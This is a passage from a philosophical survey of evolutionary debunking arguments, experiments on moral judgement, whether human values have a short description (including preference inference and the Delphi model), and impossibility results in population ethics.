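De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to settle Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and the general good. They argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves, their relatives and those who return favours. It would not have produced a belief that everyone's good matters equally, because creatures who acted on that belief would have spent their resources on strangers' children. They think people discovered that everyone's good matters equally by reason. The general ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but people can also use it to discover truths that don't help them survive, as in advanced mathematics. If this is right, the evolutionary explanation removes the support for self-interest but not for benevolence.

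One objection is that the argument discredits the wrong view. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that evolution would hardly favour a parent who cared only about their own good. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that reuses de Lazari-Radek and Singer's title, agrees that pure egoism is in at least as strong a position as pure benevolence. Evolution best explains the ordinary mixture of concern for oneself and one's family. So the argument undermines a mother's reason for giving medicine to her own child more than it undermines the egoism that worried Sidgwick.

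Evolution may also explain impartial benevolence. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, suggests that people's ancestors lived in small groups and cooperated with almost everyone they met. A general sympathy would then have been nearly as useful as a targeted one, and simpler to evolve. It would sometimes "misfire" and make people help outsiders, and later generations could have turned this into a principle about all human beings. This explanation is speculative, but so is the claim that evolution could not have produced a belief in impartial benevolence. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also concludes that benevolence is open to debunking.

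Kahane argues that reasoning can't justify an evolved concern merely by extending it. Suppose a man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass isn't special, so if he counts any grass he should count all of it. The advice is consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if evolution discredits people's concern for their families, extending that concern to everybody can't justify it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people see the truth of benevolence directly, instead of reaching it by extending an evolved concern. That answer avoids the comparison with the grass, but defenders of family loyalty can say they see the truth of their principle directly too.

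Crisp has come to doubt the rationality of self-interest for a reason that depends less on evolution. He imagines two distant planets. On one, rational beings throw away value for no reason, and on the other, they sacrifice their own good for others and give it no special weight. Crisp finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. This supports the claim that there is always some reason to produce more happiness. Crisp thinks no reasonable person would deny this claim, other things equal. But, as with Sidgwick's axiom, "other things equal" leaves room for duties to one's family. Crisp also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement about which view is true.

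### Street's general argument

De Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding to an argument that threatens every moral belief. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgements that people make almost everywhere: that they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Evolution has probably influenced all of these. Street thinks evolution gave people basic inclinations, some of which they share with chimpanzees, and that these inclinations shaped their later judgements, though genes don't determine what people believe. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill other males' offspring, and females might not blame them for it.

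Street asks how evolution is related to truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, if such truths exist. If there is no relation, people's values could match these truths only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. The other possibility is that evolution favoured people who could recognise these truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they ought to protect their children did protect them, and so had more surviving descendants, whether or not the feeling was true.

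Street argues that careful reflection would not correct the drift if evolution has distorted nearly all our values, because people can only assess some of their values by relying on others, as in reflective equilibrium. This would be like trying to clean contaminated materials with contaminated tools. The argument is strongest against a method that starts with ordinary judgements. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that it overlooks general reasoning, which evolved to be reliable for other reasons. But logic alone doesn't supply an evaluative premise, so they need reason to deliver at least one by itself, and Street doubts that it can.

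The full argument has four premises:

- **Cause.** Evolution explains people's beliefs about value.
- **No tracking.** Evolution did not select those beliefs for being true.
- **Independence.** Truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
- **Debunking.** A belief is unjustified if its cause has nothing to do with its truth and nothing else supports it.

Together they imply that no belief about value is justified. Street finds this conclusion implausible and rejects **Independence**. She thinks things became valuable because creatures began to value them. On one version of this view, a person's values are correct if that person would still hold them in reflective equilibrium. Evolution then supplied some of the values the person starts from, and it doesn't matter that it didn't select them for being true.

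The philosopher Richard Joyce accepts all four premises for moral beliefs and concludes that none of those beliefs is justified. He suggests that people might keep using moral language as a useful fiction. The selective argument also needs **Independence**, because the objection that evolved beliefs miss the truth applies only if there is an independent truth. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025), Singer says that he came to accept the objectivity of ethics while writing a book with de Lazari-Radek that appeared in 2014. So when he used the selective argument in 2005, he apparently didn't yet hold the view of ethics that it requires.

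### Whether people know that pain is bad

In his main objection to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Kahane grants that evolution can't explain the principle of benevolence. That principle requires counting everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Singer now thinks pleasure and the absence of pain are what is good. But hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits special concern for one's children, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad.

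De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, none of them has an advantage, and philosophers can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. When they learn that they admire him only because he brainwashed them, they lose their reason for thinking he is great at all, so they shouldn't simply go back to arguing about which of his qualities is greatest.

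Some beliefs about well-being might survive evolutionary debunking because evolution is unlikely to have encouraged them. Kahane mentions the views that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who accepted one of these views would have to promote contemplation or communion and ignore pain such as toothache. Almost anyone would take this as evidence that the method of selecting beliefs had gone wrong. But they would then be trusting a strong intuition over an argument, which is what Singer criticises his opponents for doing.

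Kahane argues that feeling a toothache is different from knowing that it is bad in the objective sense de Lazari-Radek and Singer have in mind, so people can't establish that it is bad in this sense just by feeling it. Street mentions patients who report that, after certain drugs or operations, they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. This suggests that the badness comes at least partly from minding the sensation. A hedonist could accept that and say it is objectively true that experiences people mind are bad for them. This seems to be the most promising defence, but it still doesn't show that one person's toothache gives anyone else a reason to help.

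The other ways to save the belief involve rejecting one of the four premises, and each helps defenders of family loyalty as well.

FitzPatrick rejects **Cause** as a complete explanation. Evolution may have influenced people's moral beliefs, but people may also hold those beliefs because they recognise good reasons for them. Someone who condemns the Taliban's attempt to murder the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai can say that it was cruel and unjust, and may condemn it for that reason. FitzPatrick compares this with believing that there are infinitely many prime numbers because one has understood Euclid's proof. The comparison assumes that there are moral reasons to recognise, so it wouldn't persuade a sceptic, and FitzPatrick offers it only as a defence. The defence works equally well for a parent who can say why children have a special claim on the people who brought them into the world.

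In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that if a claim such as "pain is bad" is true, evolution happened to push people towards the truth, and if it is false, people are badly mistaken about value whatever evolution did. Kahane sees this as a way to resist **Debunking**, but points out that it vindicates the belief only for someone who may assume that pain is bad. If utilitarians may assume that, parents may assume that they owe more to their own children. Street's denial of **Independence** also protects both beliefs, and the great deal of partiality in people's attitudes makes strict benevolence harder to defend.

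So de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument works only if evolution explains partiality but not benevolence or the belief that pain is bad. They may be right about benevolence, but it is very hard to believe that evolution made people love their children and had nothing to do with why they hate pain. Kahane seems right to conclude that utilitarians should stop using debunking arguments and defend their view in some other way. Nietzsche would probably have regarded Singer's utilitarianism as another relic of Christian morality, and debunking only partiality gives utilitarians no special protection from that suspicion.

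### The order of the cases

Experiments can reveal influences on moral judgment that have nothing to do with truth, so we don't have to speculate about prehistory to find them. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. They gave each person a series of moral cases, including versions of the switch and the footbridge, in varying order, and then asked about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

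People who considered pushing the stranger first were more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike, as though their disapproval of pushing had carried over to the switch. The order affected philosophers' judgements roughly as much as everyone else's, and it substantially changed which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse. The effect on principles matters more for axioms than the effect on single cases, because it suggests that how plausible a principle looks to an expert can depend on which examples came to mind first.

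In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect just as strong when they made people wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. It was also as strong among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. Philosophers' answers also depended on whether the wording of a choice about a deadly threat mentioned the people who would live or the people who would die.

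These experiments support a stronger debunking argument than Greene's, because its moral premise is much less controversial. Many people think it matters whether someone kills with their own hands, but hardly anyone thinks the truth of a principle depends on which example a person read first. If a philosopher would accept the doctrine of double effect after reading the examples in one order and reject it after reading them in another, at least one of those answers is wrong. The experiments don't show which, so they favor neither utilitarians nor their opponents. They also give little reason to doubt a person whose answer would be the same in either order.

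The experiments did not test Sidgwick's axioms or the axioms of expected utility, and more abstract principles may be less sensitive to examples. But the experiments do weaken one of Sidgwick's tests, which is whether a principle still seems self-evident after careful reflection. A philosopher's reflection usually includes going through cases, and the order in which she considers them may affect whether the principle seems self-evident to her.

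## Whether human values have a short description

Philosophers don't have to agree on which principles are true to ask whether a few principles would reproduce the judgements people make, as a short rule reproduces the multiplication table. If no small set can, anyone who adopts a short list of axioms will have to give up some of their present judgements.

### Measuring a description

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov helped give "short description" an exact meaning in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A one-line program can print a string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate: "print 01 half a million times". If the digits came from a million coin tosses instead, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself. There are too few short programs to produce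 most strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

The failure of past moral codes doesn't prove that no short one exists. The digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, yet a short program calculates them, and someone who saw only the digits might never guess this. Mathematicians have also proved that no program can calculate, for every string, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

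In ethics, the description would have to reproduce a table that pairs every possible situation with a verdict. Ross's list of seven duties seems to summarise much of this table, but only because his readers already know what promises, injuries and favours are. A computer program would also have to contain a way to recognise them. The program would be shorter in a programming language with a built-in command for "ungrateful", so complexity depends partly on the language. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but that amount can be large.

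The same principles can be short for a person and long for a machine. Axioms meant for people to reason with only need to be short for human readers. Much of the debate about the "complexity of value" uses the more demanding standard, that the principles be short for a machine, because it began with people asking what it would take to program human values into one.

### Why evolution left people with many ends

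In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, explains why human values might be complex. Natural selection has a single criterion, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on. A creature that cared about nothing else would eat only because food helped it reproduce, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception. People aren't like this, and nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

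Yudkowsky's explanation is that animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but it can enjoy the taste of fat. Evolution therefore produced many separate desires for things that had usually led to more offspring, such as food, sex, allies and discovery. When human ancestors could reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get what they already wanted. Rebuilding their minds around one goal would have been a much bigger change. So the single criterion of reproductive success "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and people now enjoy chocolate and Bach whether or not these help them reproduce.

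The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace and adventure. Shortening the list by saying, for example, that freedom matters only because it makes people happy would conflict with what most people believe. If freedom mattered only for that reason, a drug that made prisoners as happy as everyone else would remove any reason to release them.

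Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that people want many things for their own sake, but not that a description of these things must be very long. A list of a hundred ends, written for a human reader, would fit on a page. Kolmogorov's definition also counts only the length of a program, not how long it takes to run. In principle, a fairly short program might simulate evolution until it produced a species with values like ours, but nobody could run it, so nobody could use it to decide, for example, whether to keep a promise.

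### Goetz's stronger claim

Phil Goetz, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, thinks there is a more basic problem than the number of ends. He thinks nobody can separate a person's values from how they think and the environment they live in, so there is no list of values to shorten.

Suppose a moth flies straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle, and then circles a lamp. We could say that it mistakes the lamp for the moon, that it wants to circle lamps, or that it is only following a reflex. Goetz thinks there is no principled way to choose between these descriptions. He also tells a possibly true story about a psychology professor whose students looked interested when he walked to the left of the room and bored when he walked to the right. By the end of term, the professor was giving whole lectures from the front left corner and hadn't noticed. He may have acquired a bias towards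 the left or been acting on a preference for attentive students.

Goetz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people do depends on their beliefs, their habits of thought and their environment together.
2. We can divide these into "values" and "everything else" in several ways that fit a person's behaviour equally well.
3. The divisions agree about familiar situations but disagree about what the person's values require in new ones.
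4. So there is no single answer to what the person's values require in new situations.

People who use contraception don't think they are making a mistake about reproduction, which suggests that their values are the things they enjoy rather than whatever made the enjoyment evolve. Applied consistently, that reasoning would also make the pleasure some men take in violence a value to preserve. Goetz thinks people who reject that conclusion are relying on the values of their own time. In the *Iliad*, by contrast, Hector prays that his son will come home carrying the bloodstained armour of a man he has killed, and that his mother will be glad. Goetz concludes that values form a network that can settle into several stable patterns, none more basic than the others, and that only humans can have human values.

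However, we can often describe what something does without finding separate parts inside it. A pocket calculator may have no component that contains the rule of addition, but it still adds, and if it gives 5 for 2 + 2 it has a fault. Goetz could reply that the calculator's users decide what counts as a fault, but people also decide this about themselves. If someone told the professor about the students' trick, he would probably say he didn't care where he stood, which is a good reason to call his new behaviour a habit rather than a value. His answer would come from the same network as his other reactions, and he might have answered differently if he had grown up elsewhere, but these are weak objections when the question is what he values now. Goetz's argument is more persuasive about situations so new that people have no settled reaction to them.

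### What people would keep on reflection

Wei Dai accepts that evolution left people with complicated motives, but argues that people don't endorse all of them. For example, someone with Tourette syndrome who curses involuntarily doesn't necessarily value cursing. If people's values are the ones they would hold in reflective equilibrium, they might discard most of the motives evolution gave them and keep something simple.

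Yudkowsky counts boredom among the things people would want to preserve, since a future without it might consist of one pleasant experience repeated forever. Dai gets bored but sometimes wishes he didn't, and after some thought he can't find a good reason to turn boredom into a preference.

Other people in the same discussion replied that some values are self-protecting. A father who loves his children probably won't decide on reflection to stop caring about them, because he would judge the change partly by its effect on them. This is a good prediction about the father, but it doesn't show that his love should survive reflection, since false beliefs can be self-protecting too.

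Another reply was that even simple theories become long when made precise. A utilitarian has to specify what counts as pain, whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximise total or average happiness, and how to compare infinite populations. Dai thinks a precise version of utilitarianism might still be simple enough for people to work out and write down, whereas a thousand separate desires would not be.

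The result may depend on how much weight people give to a neat theory, as in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. Someone who already wants ethics to be simple may end up with simple values, while Ross would keep his seven duties. Dai's argument therefore weakens the inference from complicated motives to complicated values, but it gives no reason to expect most people's values to be simple.

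### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Goetz's question about whether the professor had a bias or a preference has a mathematical counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain this behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's good sense and biases.

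Many combinations fit the same behaviour. Here are five explanations of everything Nadia does:

| What Nadia wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her neighbour's safety and many other ordinary things | Fairly sensibly, with some human biases |
| The opposite of those things | As if she wanted the ordinary things |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
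| Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |

More observation can't help, because all five explanations predict the same actions in every situation. Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that this doesn't work here:

1. Take the simplest combination of planner and reward function that fits Nadia's behaviour.
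2. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour, so a program that describes her behaviour needs to be only slightly longer than one that describes the combination.
3. A few more lines turn a description of her behaviour into any of the last three explanations in the table.
4. So those three explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one possible.

The second explanation is also about as simple as the first, because we can get it from the first by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. The proof assumes a programming language in which short programs can carry out steps like these.

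Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number affects how much people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation also has to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. If the common choices in Allais's example are irrational, the people who make them want money and reason badly about it, but if the choices are rational, those people may also want certainty.

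The theorem doesn't show that human values are complex. Even if Nadia wanted only one simple thing, an observer couldn't tell it from its opposite using only her behaviour and a preference for simplicity. The observer lacks a premise about which wants are likely or what counts as choosing well, and Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The premise that people tend to get what they want would rule out the second explanation and the fourth, but not the third, in which Nadia always gets exactly what she wants. Most people would dismiss the third immediately, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about one another that they didn't get from observation alone.

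### A grammar of moral judgement

Psychologists can avoid some of this difficulty by asking people for their judgements and looking for rules that predict the answers. Some researchers model these rules on grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people are born with a universal grammar. *Psychology of moral reasoning* explains that this grammar contains a finite number of principles, with settings that differ between languages. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) propose that all humans similarly have a moral faculty that judges actions by their causes and consequences. If so, people could follow a short set of rules without being able to state them, as English speakers do when they order adjectives.

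The legal scholar John Mikhail has worked out such a grammar in detail. In his account, people unconsciously analyse an event into causes, effects and the agent's intentions, and then apply rules like those of criminal law. One rule forbids battery, or harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented. Another, a version of the doctrine of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent doesn't intend the harm as an end or a means, the good effects outweigh the bad, and there is no better option. Pushing the stranger off the footbridge is battery, and the agent intends it as a means of stopping the trolley, so the rules forbid it. The rules permit steering the trolley onto the other track because the workman's death is a side effect.

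Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested this doctrine on several thousand people over the internet in *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications*. More than eight in ten approved of steering the trolley, and only about one in ten approved of pushing the stranger. These two cases differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared two closely matched versions of the loop. In one, a man's body stops the trolley, as in Singer's case. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. About 56 per cent approved of diverting the trolley in the first version and 72 per cent in the second.

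The doctrine correctly predicts which version people find worse. But it forbids using the man to stop the trolley, which more than half of the participants approved of, so it describes only one influence on people's judgements. Participants' answers varied little with age, sex, education or religion. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about similar cases, and in every country people approved most of the switch, less of the loop and least of the footbridge. The levels of approval differed considerably between countries. We might expect this if the principles have local settings, but also if people simply learn different things.

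### Principles people follow but can't state

Most participants in the 2007 study couldn't give a justification that accounted for their judgements. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, had compared people's judgements with their justifications for three principles:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by failing to act.
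- Harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

People judged pairs of stories that differed in only one of these ways, and then had to explain any difference between their answers. Their judgements followed all three principles. Roughly four in five of those who judged an action worse than an omission could give an adequate reason. About three in five could do so for physical contact, but only about a third for the difference between a means and a side effect. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some of the principles are available to conscious reasoning and others are not.

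*Early ethics* (2026), a study of preschool children, describes the theory that these three principles are innate and come before culture and language. But people can also learn rules they can't state, so difficulty explaining a judgement doesn't show that the principle behind it is innate. Being able to state a principle doesn't make it an axiom either. Some people who noticed that they had responded to physical contact then denied that it mattered morally, so an accurate description of their judgements gave them a reason to change them.

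### Moral dumbfounding

Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia, looking for moral judgements that people couldn't defend. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, one story was about a man who must steal to save his wife's life, and the researchers expected students to reason about it calmly. Other stories were about cannibalism and about sex between a brother and sister. The researchers also offered the students juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and the chance to sign away their souls.

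The siblings in the story use contraception, are happy about what they did and tell nobody. Whenever a student gave a reason for condemning them, such as the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many students ran out of reasons but still thought the siblings had done wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from intuition, and that people usually find reasons for them afterwards.

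Critics doubt that the students lacked reasons. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* points out that they stopped offering reasons only after the interviewer had dismissed every one, and that people may not believe the story is harmless. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues gave participants a list of possible reasons, and many endorsed one based on harm or a social norm. When the researchers excluded those people, dumbfounding almost disappeared.

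But people may pick a reason from a list even if it played no part in their judgement. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Just wrong?* that when some of them checked Royzman's method, half of its exclusions were mistaken. With stricter criteria, fewer than 10 per cent were mistaken and some participants were still dumbfounded. The 2023 study also found dumbfounding in China, India and a group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, even though it counted only people who chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than Haidt's interviews suggested.

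Dumbfounding is evidence against the view that people derive judgements such as "incest is wrong" from principles about harm, but it doesn't show that these judgements follow no principle. A student who says that incest is "just wrong" may be following a very short rule that they regard as basic. Sidgwick couldn't have given a further reason for his axioms either, since he thought they needed no proof.

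### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed and tested a rule that resembles Kant's, in which people sometimes judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This rule allows someone to become a dentist, because most people wouldn't want to be dentists even if they felt free to. A rule based on what would happen if everyone actually did it would make becoming a dentist wrong, because a society of only dentists would collapse.

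The rule makes unusual predictions about harms that occur only when enough people act. In the main story, 20 people fish on a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nobody is worse off if fewer than three use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the other 19 have no interest in it. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to, because they are worried about the fish.

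The actual consequences of John's choice are the same in both versions, and no rule forbids the hook. Yet of about 600 people, 76 per cent thought he could use it when nobody else was interested, and 44 per cent when everyone was interested. Perhaps participants assumed that the 19 people who held back had established a norm. To test this, the researchers compared a lake where the fish would collapse if more than five people used the hook with one where any number could use it safely. In both stories, the others wanted to use the hook but refused out of commitment to traditional fishing. On the vulnerable lake, 51 per cent approved of John using it, compared with 93 per cent on the safe one.

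In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if all the fishermen used it too. His business doesn't depend on fish, so his plan would still work if everyone did the same, and John's maxim passes Kant's test on Korsgaard's practical reading. But only 42 per cent of participants approved when the fishermen were interested in the oil, compared with 71 per cent when they weren't. So when people ask "what if everyone did that?", they seem to be thinking about everyone's welfare rather than whether the plan would defeat itself, which is closer to a utilitarian test for rules than to Kant's.

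The researchers then asked 350 people about the fishing story six times, with a different number of interested people each time. Of the participants, 55 per cent always found John's choice acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply where the fish would start to suffer. A formula with two adjustable numbers fitted this group's answers well. But the researchers had excluded half the original participants for failing questions about the story, so the proportions may differ among people who read less carefully.

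These results help interpret another study, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), which asked people when someone may cut in line. The proportion who approved varied by degrees from one situation to the next. The study treats this as a hint that people weren't using a simple rule, since "don't cut" would produce low approval everywhere. But a group's average can also vary by degrees when each person follows a simple rule, if different people follow different rules. In the fishing story, nearly three-quarters of the participants gave the same answer every time.

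The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) places universalising alongside other ways of working out what people could agree to, such as imagining how they would bargain. Levine and colleagues also think it is only one method among several. Few people would explain what is wrong with punching someone by asking what would happen if everybody did it. If people switch between methods, a full description of their judgements has to cover each method and when they use it.

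### Simple formulas against a neural network

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions, enough to test whether simple rules miss something that a more flexible method can find. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses about 15 million of these decisions, in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

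Their simplest formulas give each group a score and predict that people will usually save the group with the higher one. They compared these formulas with a neural network, a program that learns its own patterns from examples:

| Model | What it uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Penalties for having to swerve and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Character values only | A value for each of 20 types, such as girl, doctor or dog | 71.9% |
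| Rules and character values | All 22 of these numbers | 75.6% |
| Extended formula | The same, plus further rules and combinations of rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | Over 3,000 adjustable numbers | 76.8% |

No model could predict every choice correctly, because people disagreed about the same dilemmas. The best possible model would always predict the majority's choice and be right 80.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the formula with 22 numbers achieves about 84 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing.

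The researchers found the further rules by looking for dilemmas in which the formula and the network disagreed. Comparing the formula directly with people's answers would have been misleading, because some answers were flukes. In one dilemma, 99 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, though at most 26 per cent did in any of 44 similar dilemmas. Comparing the formula with the network revealed that the formula often predicted people would save an animal crossing legally over a human crossing illegally, when most people would save the human. So the researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals.

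The description then needed an exception for criminals. In a new experiment, people choosing between saving a dog and saving a human saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. Another experiment suggested that people blame children less for crossing illegally when no adult is with them. Each discovery improved the description slightly and made it longer.

These results show that a short formula can predict most of what is predictable about these choices. But the task is much easier in the Moral Machine than in ordinary moral life, because each scenario already labels people by type and includes only a few facts. The formula doesn't need to identify who is a criminal or who is in danger. Each scenario also offers only two options, whereas someone deciding how to tell a friend that her novel is bad has to think of the options first.

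### What a good fit would show

The Delphi study removed some of these restrictions. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, and published a journal version of the work in 2025. Users could describe almost any act in a sentence. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Human judges accepted more than 92 per cent of its answers to new test cases. But an early version also classed genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, so performance on ordinary cases was a poor guide to performance on some extraordinary ones.

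Delphi's success shows that moral judgements have patterns that a machine can learn from examples, but it doesn't show that the patterns are simple. Delphi has about 11 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody can read a set of principles from them. Its size doesn't show that the patterns are complex either, since a large network can learn to add even though the rule for addition takes only a few lines. At most, the size of a successful model puts an upper limit on how long a description needs to be. The human genome, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, puts another limit on whatever part of people's values comes from their genes alone. That is far too long for a list of axioms, but much shorter than some claims about the complexity of human values might suggest.

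If someone found a short, accurate formula, people might not want to adopt it as a set of axioms. The Moral Machine formula predicts choices well partly because it gives criminals a lower value than other people. It also has to favour fit pedestrians over fat ones, as participants tended to do. Many participants would be embarrassed to see these preferences written down as first principles, and some would try to stop acting on them.

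An axiom can also be true even if it poorly predicts people's moral judgments. The rule "save the greatest number" is a poor predictor of people's answers about the footbridge case, but Singer thinks they should change their answers. His opponents can't use the poor fit against him unless they have a reason to trust those answers more than his principle, and no measure of complexity can provide that reason.

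## Whether the most compelling principles are consistent

Someone who trusts principles more than verdicts about cases has a problem if two of those principles conflict, as Sidgwick found with self-interest and benevolence. Philosophers and economists have studied such conflicts most precisely in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. They have identified several small sets of very plausible principles and proved that the principles in each set can't all be true.

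### From a happy million to a drab hundred million

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people. If the number of people can vary, anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must accept that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion.

Many philosophers took this as a reason not to add up welfare. But Parfit found that people can reach the same conclusion from principles that don't mention adding. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a short version of the argument with three axioms:

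- Benign addition: making everyone in a world better off, and adding new people whose lives are worth living, makes the world better.
- Equality: if two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
- Transitivity: if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

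Positive numbers stand for lives worth living, negative numbers for lives worse than no life at all, and 0 for a neutral life. We assume that the worlds are alike in freedom, knowledge and everything else except welfare.

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| B | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
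| C | The same 100 million as in B, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

B is better than A by benign addition, because the original million each gain a point and the other 99 million have lives worth living. C is better than B by the equality axiom. So by transitivity C is better than A.

The lives in C could be much worse than 3. Suppose we add slightly more than 20 billion people at 0.005 instead of 99 million at 1. The average is then just under 0.01, so a world in which everyone has 0.01 is better still.

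Huemer defends benign addition by pointing out that everyone who would exist in either world would choose B over A out of self-interest. The original million gain, and the others would rather live at 1 than not live at all. Philosophers who ignore the interests of people who would exist in only one of the worlds still have to count the million who gain.

Huemer supports the equality axiom by noting that most people think equality is good and almost nobody thinks it is bad. But the axiom makes it easy to overlook how much some people lose. Each of the original million people loses 98 points so that 99 million others can gain 2 each. Anyone who doubts that many small gains can outweigh a large loss has a reason to doubt this step.

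It is hard to be confident in all three axioms and still reject the conclusion. *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked 14 people how likely each axiom was to be true. The median answers were 85.5 per cent for a version of benign addition, 90 for equality and 98 for transitivity. Someone with those figures must think the conclusion at least 73.5 per cent likely, because the chances that each axiom is false total only 26.5 per cent. The six people who also rated the conclusion gave it a median of 27.5 per cent. They weren't necessarily inconsistent, since the products of each person's figures for the three axioms also had a median of 27.5 per cent.

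### Arrhenius's theorem

A critic of Huemer could reject benign addition, and an admirer could accept the repugnant conclusion and stop there. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that make both responses harder. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
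2. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit, however badly off that person is.
3. Raising enough badly off people to some higher level is at least as good as letting one person stay slightly above that level.
4. There is some number of people, with some level of suffering, such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
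5. Whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

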